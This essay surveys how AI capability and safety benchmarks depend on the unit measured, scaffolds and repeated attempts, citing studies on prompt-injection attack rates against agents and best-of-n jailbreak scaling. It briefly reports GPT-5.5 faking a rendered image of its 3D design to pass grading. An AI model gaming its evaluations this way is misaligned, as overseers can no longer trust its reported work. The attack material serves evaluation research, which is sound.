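A hypothetical job has ten tasks, each of which takes a person an hour. AI can do nine of them without error, and the other needs a person. Checking AI's work takes 20 minutes, whether the work is one task or several in a row.

| Rule | Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Exposure of 0.9 | The occupation is among the most exposed |
| All tasks | Not met | AI cannot replace the worker entirely |
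| Chain | 80 minutes of human work if the tenth task comes first or last, 100 if it comes in the middle | One person can do the work of six or seven |

The average of 0.9 assumes that AI needs no extra software. If all nine tasks needed some, the score would be 0.45 and the occupation would fall below the 0.5 cutoff. Even a score of 0.9 means only that nine of the ten hours of work would take no more than four and a half, so the person could still have up to five and a half hours of work. With a separate check for each task, the person would work for four hours. If the tasks ran as a single chain, one check would replace nine, and the person would work for an hour and twenty minutes.

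So an average can understate the effect on employment as well as overstate it. The "all tasks" rule is the right test of whether a firm could do without the worker altogether, and Frey and Osborne also used it to label occupations automatable. But it is a poor guide to how many workers the firm needs. Here the occupation would still exist, but if demand stays the same, most of the people in it may lose their jobs.

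Now suppose AI can attempt the tenth task but gets it right only one time in three. A chain of all ten tasks then needs three tries on average, and at 20 minutes per check, the checking takes 60 minutes. This is less than the 80 minutes it takes to check a chain of nine once and have a person spend an hour on the tenth task. The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure and that repeated runs add no time or expense. Where a missed error would do serious damage, a person should probably still do the tenth task.

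Demirer and colleagues tested the idea of chains by combining O*NET tasks with exposure ratings and records of Claude use. They found that the tasks people give to AI tend to be next to each other in a workflow. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, AI did less of the work where those tasks were scattered. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to give them to AI where they also gave it the neighbouring tasks. These results are evidence against treating tasks as independent, but they depend on how closely the order of tasks in each occupation, which a GPT model supplied, matches real workflows.

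Employment figures don't yet show whether the average or the O-ring model is more accurate. Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers in the most exposed quarter with those who had no observed exposure, and found no clear difference in unemployment since the release of ChatGPT. That result fits an O-ring model, in which jobs disappear only once AI covers all their tasks, but it fits slow adoption equally well.

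### Single work products and whole projects

Exposure scores are judgements about descriptions of tasks, whereas capability tests have AI do the work. How much of the economy these tests cover depends on the unit of analysis. Mercor, which develops an AI benchmark itself, examined 29 benchmarks in *A benchmark map of the US economy* and found that they covered 208 of 923 occupations (23%) but only 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%). The share of occupations is higher because an occupation counts as covered if just one of its tasks is sufficiently tested.

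GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test longer pieces of work, and their scores have been far apart. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals write 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a client. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, agents attempt 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work.

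*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the best system, GPT-5.2 Pro, won or tied on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. The best GDPval score is probably higher now, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since then.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, gives the scores that Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

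The July figure later became 15.8% because the number of projects changed. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explained that US export controls had interrupted testing of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. A score of 16.1% fits 35 successes in 218 projects, and 15.8% fits 38 in 240. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have given 14.6%.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use fairly similar units, so the gap between their results is weak evidence that AI can manage single products but not whole projects. Both tests count each finished piece of work once and treat a tie with the professional as a success. Remote Labor Index projects did take professionals longer, with an average of 29 hours compared with 7 for GDPval tasks, but a few very long projects raise that average, and the median is 11.5 hours.

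In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken and found that the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The agents failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes. They failed on most projects overall, and longer projects may differ in kind from shorter ones, so the result doesn't show that length never matters. But it does make length a doubtful explanation for a gap of 70 percentage points, because agents should fail more often on longer projects if length is the main obstacle.

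A more likely explanation is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its outputs are usually office documents. The Remote Labor Index has more 3D modelling, video, architecture and audio, and Brand and Burnham point out that AI is generally weaker at such work than at text. Its projects were also real freelance commissions, while professionals created the GDPval tasks for the test.

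The grading method can change a score by as much as a new generation of models does. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models much as people did. In one case, the judge would have had to open a 3D file to discover that GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake the picture of its design.

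Changing the grading standard can also change which model leads. On AA-Briefcase, another test of professional work, Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons, 1,800 points to 1,785, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. But Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often. The units and models were the same under both standards, so a buyer would have to decide whether the overall impression or meeting the written requirements matters more.

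The scaffolds also differ. On GDPval, OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, but tested Claude through the public Claude website. The first agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better scaffolds.

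Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* allows results to be counted by dollar as well as by project, because it also reports the money an agent would have earned. The average project is worth about $633 and the median $200. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would therefore automate 50% of projects but no more than about a sixth of their total value. Counting by project is more useful to a client with a single project to commission, while counting by dollar is better for estimating how much freelance income is at stake.

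Neither test covers a whole job. The agent gets complete instructions at the start and hands in one result, with no client to question and no colleagues to consult. If agents score high, Brand and Burnham expect people to delegate more and spend more time checking, much as programmers already do, but they don't expect AI to replace whole professions.

The research group Epoch AI came closer to measuring a whole job by testing models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) scored the results against a list of requirements, and the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models nor any of the four others tested met the standard Epoch expects of an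 employee.

A system could average 65% and still fail that standard on every task. The average could come from ten tasks that are each about two-thirds right, and a manager would then have to finish every one by hand. It could also come from six or seven perfect results and three or four poor ones, and the manager could then hand over most of the work after finding out which tasks to keep.

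## The model alone or the model with its scaffold

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose partly because the models improved and partly because their scaffolds did. Safety test scores can also combine the effects of the model and the scaffold. Many safety benchmarks, though, score a bare model's reply to a prompt, so they leave out the scaffold.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, distinguishes tests of model safety, which examine a model and its output, from tests of agent safety, which examine a model working through a particular scaffold in a particular environment. The scaffold may add instructions, split the question into parts, have a second copy of the model criticise a draft, or make several attempts and keep one result. It may also feed in web pages and files, some of which could contain an attacker's instructions, and it determines which actions the model can take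 without permission.

This matters differently for two common claims. "This model is safer than that one" compares two models, while "this deployed system is safe enough" compares one system with a limit. The score of a model in a scaffold can be written as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The scaffold effect is the same for every model, and the interaction is the additional effect specific to one pairing of model and scaffold. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 10 points may put a system below the limit, but it leaves the models in the same order. A scaffold can reverse the order of two models only if its effects on them differ by more than the gap between their scores.

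### The same questions with and without a scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) put the same questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

The questions came from four sets of tests. BBQ has questions about social bias, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench into the third set, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that look dangerous. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Gringras had 60,112 scored answers after exclusions, which included all of Gemini's sycophancy answers because a different Gemini model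 had produced them.

The three scaffolds worked as follows:

- ReAct lets the model reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, answer these, and a final call combines their answers.

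With direct calls, 75.9% of answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two percentage points as negligible, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

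The result for ReAct is weak evidence about agents in general, because the models called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with usable records. In the rest, about three-quarters, they answered in one call with a longer prompt. An agent that browses the web or runs code is exposed to much more than a longer prompt.

The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is small because larger effects cancel out. The critic raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points. On BBQ, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when it did. This pattern is consistent with the critic making models too ready to say they can't tell.

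Sycophancy shows how far an average over models can mislead. This table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

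The map-reduce scaffold barely changed the average score, but it reversed the order of Opus and GPT-5.2. Opus led by 6.5 points when called directly and trailed by 13.6 points with map-reduce. On this measure, the better choice between the two models depends on whether the user plans to call the model directly or through the scaffold.

A scaffold can also change whether a single model passes a test. On BBQ questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer, DeepSeek made a biased choice 2.7% of the time when called directly and 28.9% of the time through a map-reduce scaffold. If the limit were 5%, DeepSeek would pass when called directly but fail with the scaffold.

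### How map-reduce loses part of the question

Most of these questions were multiple choice. The map-reduce scaffold passed the answer options to the step that splits the question and to the final step, but seldom to the workers in between. Gringras recorded the text sent at each step in 150 runs, some of which had no answer options. Signs of options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 inputs to the first, second and third workers. The workers therefore usually answered open questions, and the final step had to match their answers to options the workers had not seen.

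To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus had answered 189 of them safely when called directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama. Missing options therefore seem to explain much of the decline for most of the models, though the new prompt also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped.

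Longer reasoning does not seem to cause the drop in scores under map-reduce. Gringras asked five models to reason step by step on a similar mix of 200 questions, without splitting each question. Their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on sycophancy, which the test with restored options did not cover, so the difference needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that some sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions to the workers, which happened on 50% of the items for Opus and 26% for Llama. Opus resisted the user's view on 19% of the items with this repetition and 46% of those without it, and Llama did so on 12% and 36%. This correlation may not be causal, because a model may repeat the user's views most often on questions where it would have agreed anyway.

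The 7.3-point drop applies to anyone who runs these questions through this scaffold. But people rarely give an assistant lettered options, so some of the drop might disappear in ordinary use. Other scaffolds of the same type may also have different effects. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, let its workers see the original question and lowered accuracy by 4 points. A company therefore can't estimate its product's safety from the type of scaffold alone.

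### An effect of question format

Gringras also tested the effect of the answer format by having five models answer 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points are effects of measurement. Both formats use the same unit, one question answered by one model, but they differ in the question's wording and the scoring method. A program reads off the chosen letter in one format, and another model judges the text in the other. Each model could behave equally safely in both formats and still get different scores.

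A scaffold that kept the question whole made almost no difference in this experiment. Gringras sent the full question to three workers and combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it. Comparing a multiple-choice test of the model alone with an open-ended test of an agent could therefore suggest that the scaffold has a large effect when it has almost none.

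Format may also change which model ranks first. On the 70 sycophancy questions in this experiment, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus won 75% to 60% in open-ended answers. However, Opus led GPT-5.2 on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions when called directly, so the reversal may be partly due to the particular 70 questions.

### Small average effects and an uncertain overall score

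Gringras also estimated how much of the variation between safe and unsafe answers each factor explained. The benchmark accounted for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Most of the remaining variation was between answers from the same combination of model, scaffold and benchmark.

Scaffolds matter more than their small share of the variation implies. The benchmark's share is large mainly because the tests differ in difficulty, with about 91% of direct answers scored safe on BBQ and 34% on sycophancy. The scaffold's share covers only its average effect, so a scaffold that raised half of the models by 17 points and lowered the other half by 17 would contribute nothing. When all their interactions are included, the scaffold accounts for about 3.3% of the variation and the model for about 4.7%. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between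 its best and worst setups.

Developers and regulators might still want one overall safety score per model. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be using a coefficient, G, that ranges from 0 to 1. G is the share of the variation in models' average scores that comes from differences between the models that should also appear with other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

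The interval is so wide that the overall score could be useless or very good. It is wide largely because the calculation included only five models. The estimate also moved a good deal when the data changed, for example rising to 0.58 when sycophancy was left out. The result gives no support to a release decision based on an overall score, though it does not show that such a score is unreliable.

The study covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but doesn't test dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The average loss from map-reduce was 7.3 points with Opus's results included and 5.6 without them.

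### Safety when the agent can act

Other tests let agents change files, install software and send messages. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 harmless assignments, each with an attacker's instruction hidden in material such as a web page or a configuration file. They ran every case three times and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the attack succeeded. Four models worked through all three scaffolds, with these attack success rates:

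| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

MiniMax M3 was safer than GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was safer on Nanobot. The 14-point gap on Nanobot is large compared with the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were 1.6 and 4.2 points for the two models.

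Suppose a company accepts an attack success rate of up to 20%. GLM-5.2 passes on Nanobot and MiniMax M3 passes on Hermes, but all other combinations fail. On this evidence, the company can approve only those two systems, not either model for general use.

The models still made a difference. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in every scaffold, though it tied with DeepSeek on Hermes. A buyer who knew only the model's name would have had good reason to avoid Kimi, but no reliable way to choose between MiniMax and GLM.

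A scaffold can also make an agent look safe by making it less capable, because an agent that can't install a program can't install a malicious one. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by pairing each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless version and scoring an agent's safety only on tasks where it completed the harmless version. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold completed 92.0% of the harmless versions and caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks paired with those.

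Feng and colleagues tested 51 pairings from 11 models and five scaffolds. They found that the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more, while weaker models remained vulnerable with every scaffold. Their method makes agents harder to compare, since two agents may qualify on different tasks. If one completes only the easier harmless versions, its harm rate is measured on an easier set of risks. A fair comparison would use only the tasks for which both agents qualified.

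### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Most evidence on how well model rankings hold up concerns ability rather than safety. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks, including tests of programming, web browsing and customer service, along with a smaller second collection.

They introduced a measure called inter-scaffold reliability, which shows how far two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks. With enough tasks, it approaches

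V(model) ÷ (V(model) + V(interaction))

where V(model) is the variance between models averaged over scaffolds, and V(interaction) is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly in particular scaffolds. A value of 1 means that the scaffolds order the models identically. If the two variances are equal, the value is 0.5.

The estimates ran from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers. Changing the scaffold can largely reorder the models on Online-Mind2Web, but they would keep most of their order on CORE-Bench Hard. The individual estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

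Rankings of complete systems were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of models (0.148 to 0.841) from the same runs. If a model does well only in one scaffold, that advantage is useful information for someone buying that exact system, but it counts as error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

Adding more tasks of the same kind barely helps with the second question. In slightly simplified form, the reliability of a ranking of models is

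V(model) ÷ (V(model) + V(interaction) ÷ number of scaffolds + V(task) ÷ number of tasks)

where V(task) is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others. Suppose the first two variances are 1 and the third is 10. With one scaffold and 50 tasks, the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.2), or 0.45. An infinite number of tasks removes only the 0.2 and raises it to 0.50. Keeping 50 tasks but using four scaffolds raises it to 0.69.

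Hardy and colleagues found the same limit in the real data. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, reports that changing the scaffold altered scores on eight benchmarks but left the rankings roughly the same. The two findings are compatible. That analysis predicts rankings from averages over earlier scaffolds, so a scaffold that suits one company's models unusually well has little influence, whereas inter-scaffold reliability compares one scaffold directly with another. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, because a change of scaffold is less likely to reverse the order of a weak and a strong model than that of two nearly equal ones. Neither result shows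 that safety rankings behave the same way.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Leaderboards often lack results for many pairings of model and scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran every combination of five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The test used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

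One of the three scaffolds was ReAct. Another had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing the work, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. At Level 2, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 26 for Haiku 4.5, 22 for Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the scaffold that had a reviewing role.

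Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. The prediction held at Level 1 for Anthropic's models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable of the three. At Level 2, though, Opus had the largest gap, so better models won't necessarily make the choice of scaffold less important.

The size of the gap depends on how technical failures are counted. A fault in Anthropic's API ended many attempts early, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds. The figures above exclude those attempts. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus at Level 2 from 28 points to 14.

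That choice also determines whether the scaffold reverses a ranking. With ReAct, Gemini beat Opus at Level 2 by about 69% to 56%. With the reviewing scaffold, Opus beat Gemini by 84% to 75% if the failed attempts are left out, but Opus scored about 70% if they count as wrong. A buyer who would face the same fault should count the failed attempts, but someone comparing the models' abilities should leave them out.

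Part of the gap between ReAct and the other scaffolds may also come from their tools, because ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool and a text editor. Gemini scored 75% with the reviewing scaffold and 86% with the one that planned first, although both had the same tools, so the way a scaffold organises the work can make a difference of about 11 points by itself.

It is easy to read too much into smaller comparisons. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and the noise from running each task only once was about 13 points.

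### The case for testing the system

People use whole systems, and the results above show that testing the bare model can be a poor guide to how those systems behave. Cherep and colleagues add that an agent's surroundings also matter. In earlier experiments, they intercepted the pages of an online shop and changed the prices, ratings and persuasive messages that an agent saw. The agents were far more sensitive to these changes than human shoppers were, which a test without a shop could not have revealed.

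They also cite an example that does not involve language models, in which Voelcker and co-authors found that standard learning algorithms ranked differently on two apparently equivalent versions of a task. If so, rankings may still change when the model and the scaffold are held constant.

Testing the system also lets testers examine failures unrelated to the model's answers. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent stays within its permissions, whether it reaches its goal by valid steps, and whether the system is stable. A scaffold must pass all three to count as safe to deploy, so a good average can't make up for an agent that reads files without permission.

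Gringras recommends testing systems intended as agents with at least one scaffold that breaks up the question, and checking which safety instructions reach each worker. The second recommendation seems especially useful because a developer can find a missing instruction by reading the text sent to each worker, without running a whole benchmark.

### The case for keeping the model as a unit

The main argument for testing models alone is that there are far fewer models than systems. Feng and colleagues needed 86,496 runs to cover their 51 pairings on one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full set of nine agent benchmarks at more than $47,000. They estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and rank models with a reliability of about 0.71, but that is still a lot to spend every time somebody updates a scaffold.

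Scaffolds also change after a model's release. A developer that publishes a safety report on release day can't test products that its customers haven't built yet. Results for the model alone remain valid as long as the model stays the same, and every customer can use them as a starting point. A result for the model with a particular scaffold may be out of date after the next software update.

Scaffolds also make models harder to compare. If each laboratory tests its own model in its own scaffold, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the scaffold. Using one scaffold for every model only partly solves this, because some developers train their models to work with a particular scaffold. Calling the model directly, without a scaffold, isn't neutral either, because the instructions and answer format may suit some models better than others.

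A better way to keep the model as the unit is to test every model in the same few scaffolds and report the average and spread of each model's scores. This takes more work than a single test but much less than testing every product. It also shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of scaffold.

### Which claim each unit supports

| Claim | What to test | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
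| Model A is generally safer than model B | Both models in the same range of scaffolds | A lead on average that survives most changes of scaffold |
| Model A is safer than model B in this product | Both models in the product's scaffold | A lead in that scaffold |
| This product is safe enough | The complete system in realistic conditions | A failure rate below a limit set in advance |
| This model cannot do a dangerous task | The model in the strongest scaffolds that testers can build | Failure even in those scaffolds |

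The last claim is about a model, but a test of the bare model supports it least. A weak scaffold can hide an ability that a better one would reveal, and an attacker could build the better one. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its own results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time improving the scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others, so its comparisons between models may partly reflect the difference in effort.

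The bare model's results are still useful for deciding what to test first in a finished product. A high rate of sycophancy or bias in direct calls is a reason to look for the same problem in the product. A low rate is weaker evidence, since Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the five models when called directly but not in map-reduce.

In tests by Bai and colleagues, the attack success rate against GLM-5.2 was 12.6% with Nanobot and 54.7% with OpenClaw. A company that changes the scaffold but keeps the model should therefore repeat its safety tests, just as it would after changing the model. For a minor update, it may be enough to rerun the cases closest to what changed and a sample of the rest.

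## One attempt or many

For a given model and scaffold, the measured failure rate still depends on how many attempts testers make at each item and how they combine the results. People often call repeated attempts "best of n", a phrase that can refer to three quantities: the chance that at least one of the n attempts succeeds, the chance that all of them succeed, or the chance that the answer a selector picks is a success.

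### Three meanings of "best of n"

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts and makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is 99.8%, and the chance that all five are is 17%. A product that shows the user one of the five answers at random is right 70% of the time. If it shows the most common answer instead, it is right at least 84% of the time, since three correct answers out of five always form a majority. But on a question that the model gets right only 30% of the time, showing the most common answer lowers accuracy to 16% if the wrong answers are all the same.

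Success on at least one attempt measures the danger from a persistent misuser only if the misuser can recognise a success. An attacker who wants an agent to forward private messages knows the attack has worked when the messages arrive. But someone who collects 100 sets of technical instructions, of which one is correct, may not know which to follow, in which case the measure overstates the danger.

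Success on all k attempts measures reliability for a user, and it equals 100% minus the rate of at least one failure in k attempts. If at least one of 20 attack attempts succeeds on 30% of items, the system gives safe answers to all 20 on the other 70%.

Testers of a product that samples several answers and shows the user one should score the answer shown. Suppose the product generates ten answers, each with a 5% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is 40%, but a random choice shows the user a harmful answer only 5% of the time. A selector that avoids harmful answers whenever it can fails only when all ten are harmful, about once in ten trillion cases. A selector that rewards detail might choose any harmful answer over a refusal, and would then show harmful answers 40% of the time.

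A label such as "attack success, k = 10" does not by itself show whether a higher k makes success harder or easier to achieve. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how randomness affects jailbreak results, uses a measure that gets stricter as the number of evaluations k rises, because it filters out prompts that worked only by chance. Success within k attempts, by contrast, can only rise with k.

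### Estimating success at k from recorded attempts

Testers don't know an item's true success rate, so they have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If they made n attempts at an item and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate for any k up to n is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain no success. Testers calculate the estimate for each item and then average over the items.

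Suppose two of ten attempts succeeded and the testers want to estimate the chance of at least one success in five attempts. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include neither success. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

A tester might instead put the observed rate of 20% into the formula for independent attempts, which gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. That method is biased, meaning its average over many repeated tests differs from the true value. For example, if an item's true rate is 50%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 75%. A test of two attempts has no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two a quarter of the time. The formula applied to the observed rates gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, an average of 62.5%. The standard estimate gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages to the correct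 75%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) credits this estimator to Chen and co-authors (2021). The matching estimate of the probability that all k attempts succeed is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k). With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 3, that is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%, whereas cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51%.

Neither estimate works when k is greater than n. Testers who make ten attempts at each item can't tell what would happen after a hundred unless they assume something about how the rates vary between items.

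### When items differ

Systems with the same average failure rate on one attempt can differ widely in how often they fail at least once over many attempts. With an average of 3%, the share of items with at least one failure in 100 attempts can be anywhere from 3% to 95%, even if attempts at each item are independent. It is 3% if the system always fails on 3% of items and never on the rest, because further attempts then change nothing, and 95% if every item has a 3% chance of failure on each attempt.

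Measuring harm over several attempts at each request instead of one can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose system A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every request, while system B gives one 60% of the time on 5% of requests and never on the rest. After k attempts at each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99^k for A and 0.05 × (1 − 0.4^k) for B.

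| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 4.90% | 4.95% |
| 6 | 5.85% | 4.98% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5.0% |

A looks three times safer than B at one attempt, but B looks safer from six attempts onward, and more than twelve times safer at 100. The systems, requests and scoring are the same in every row.

If the unit is the single answer, A ranks as safer than B however many attempts are made. Over 100 attempts at each of 1,000 requests, A gives about 1,000 harmful answers and B about 3,000. But A's harmful answers are spread over about 634 requests, while B's all come from the same 50. A is the better choice where every harmful answer does separate damage, as when a chatbot insults customers. B is better where the first harmful answer to a request does most of the damage and a misuser can try each request at least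 six times, unless the 50 requests it fails on are the most dangerous ones.

The choice also depends on the rest of the system. If the provider suspends users after three suspicious attempts, and they can't open new accounts, A remains safer on either count. B is probably easier to repair, though, because unlike A it has weak spots to find. Five attempts at each request would expose 99% of them, and the developer could then work on those requests.

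### How exponential curves become a power law

Differences between items also explain a pattern in how success grows with the number of attempts. Brown and co-authors had found it in language models solving maths problems. Hughes and co-authors, in the original best-of-n attack study, found that attack success against frontier models kept rising as they allowed more attempts. In both cases, Schaeffer and colleagues write, the average success rate over the items roughly followed

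−log(success at k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. When success is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of items on which no attempt has yet succeeded. The formula is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by the same amount.

This is puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt on a single item should fall exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If the item's success rate is p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so each additional attempt multiplies that chance by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the data on 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests, and found that each item did follow an exponential curve and that the power law appeared only in the average.

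Suppose the items' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of items still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1 ÷ (k + 1). So 10% of items remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every item instead had a success rate of 50%, the same average, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts and practically none after 99.

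After k attempts, almost all items with a success rate well above 1/k have been solved at least once, and most items with a rate well below 1/k have not. As k grows, the average curve therefore depends more and more on how many items have rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of items with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−b). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. The even spread has b = 1. With b = 0.3, many more items have rates near zero, and a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share.

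Success against one of the attacked models, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than a power law. The explanation accounts for this too, because every request succeeded at least once within the allowed attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise in the average.

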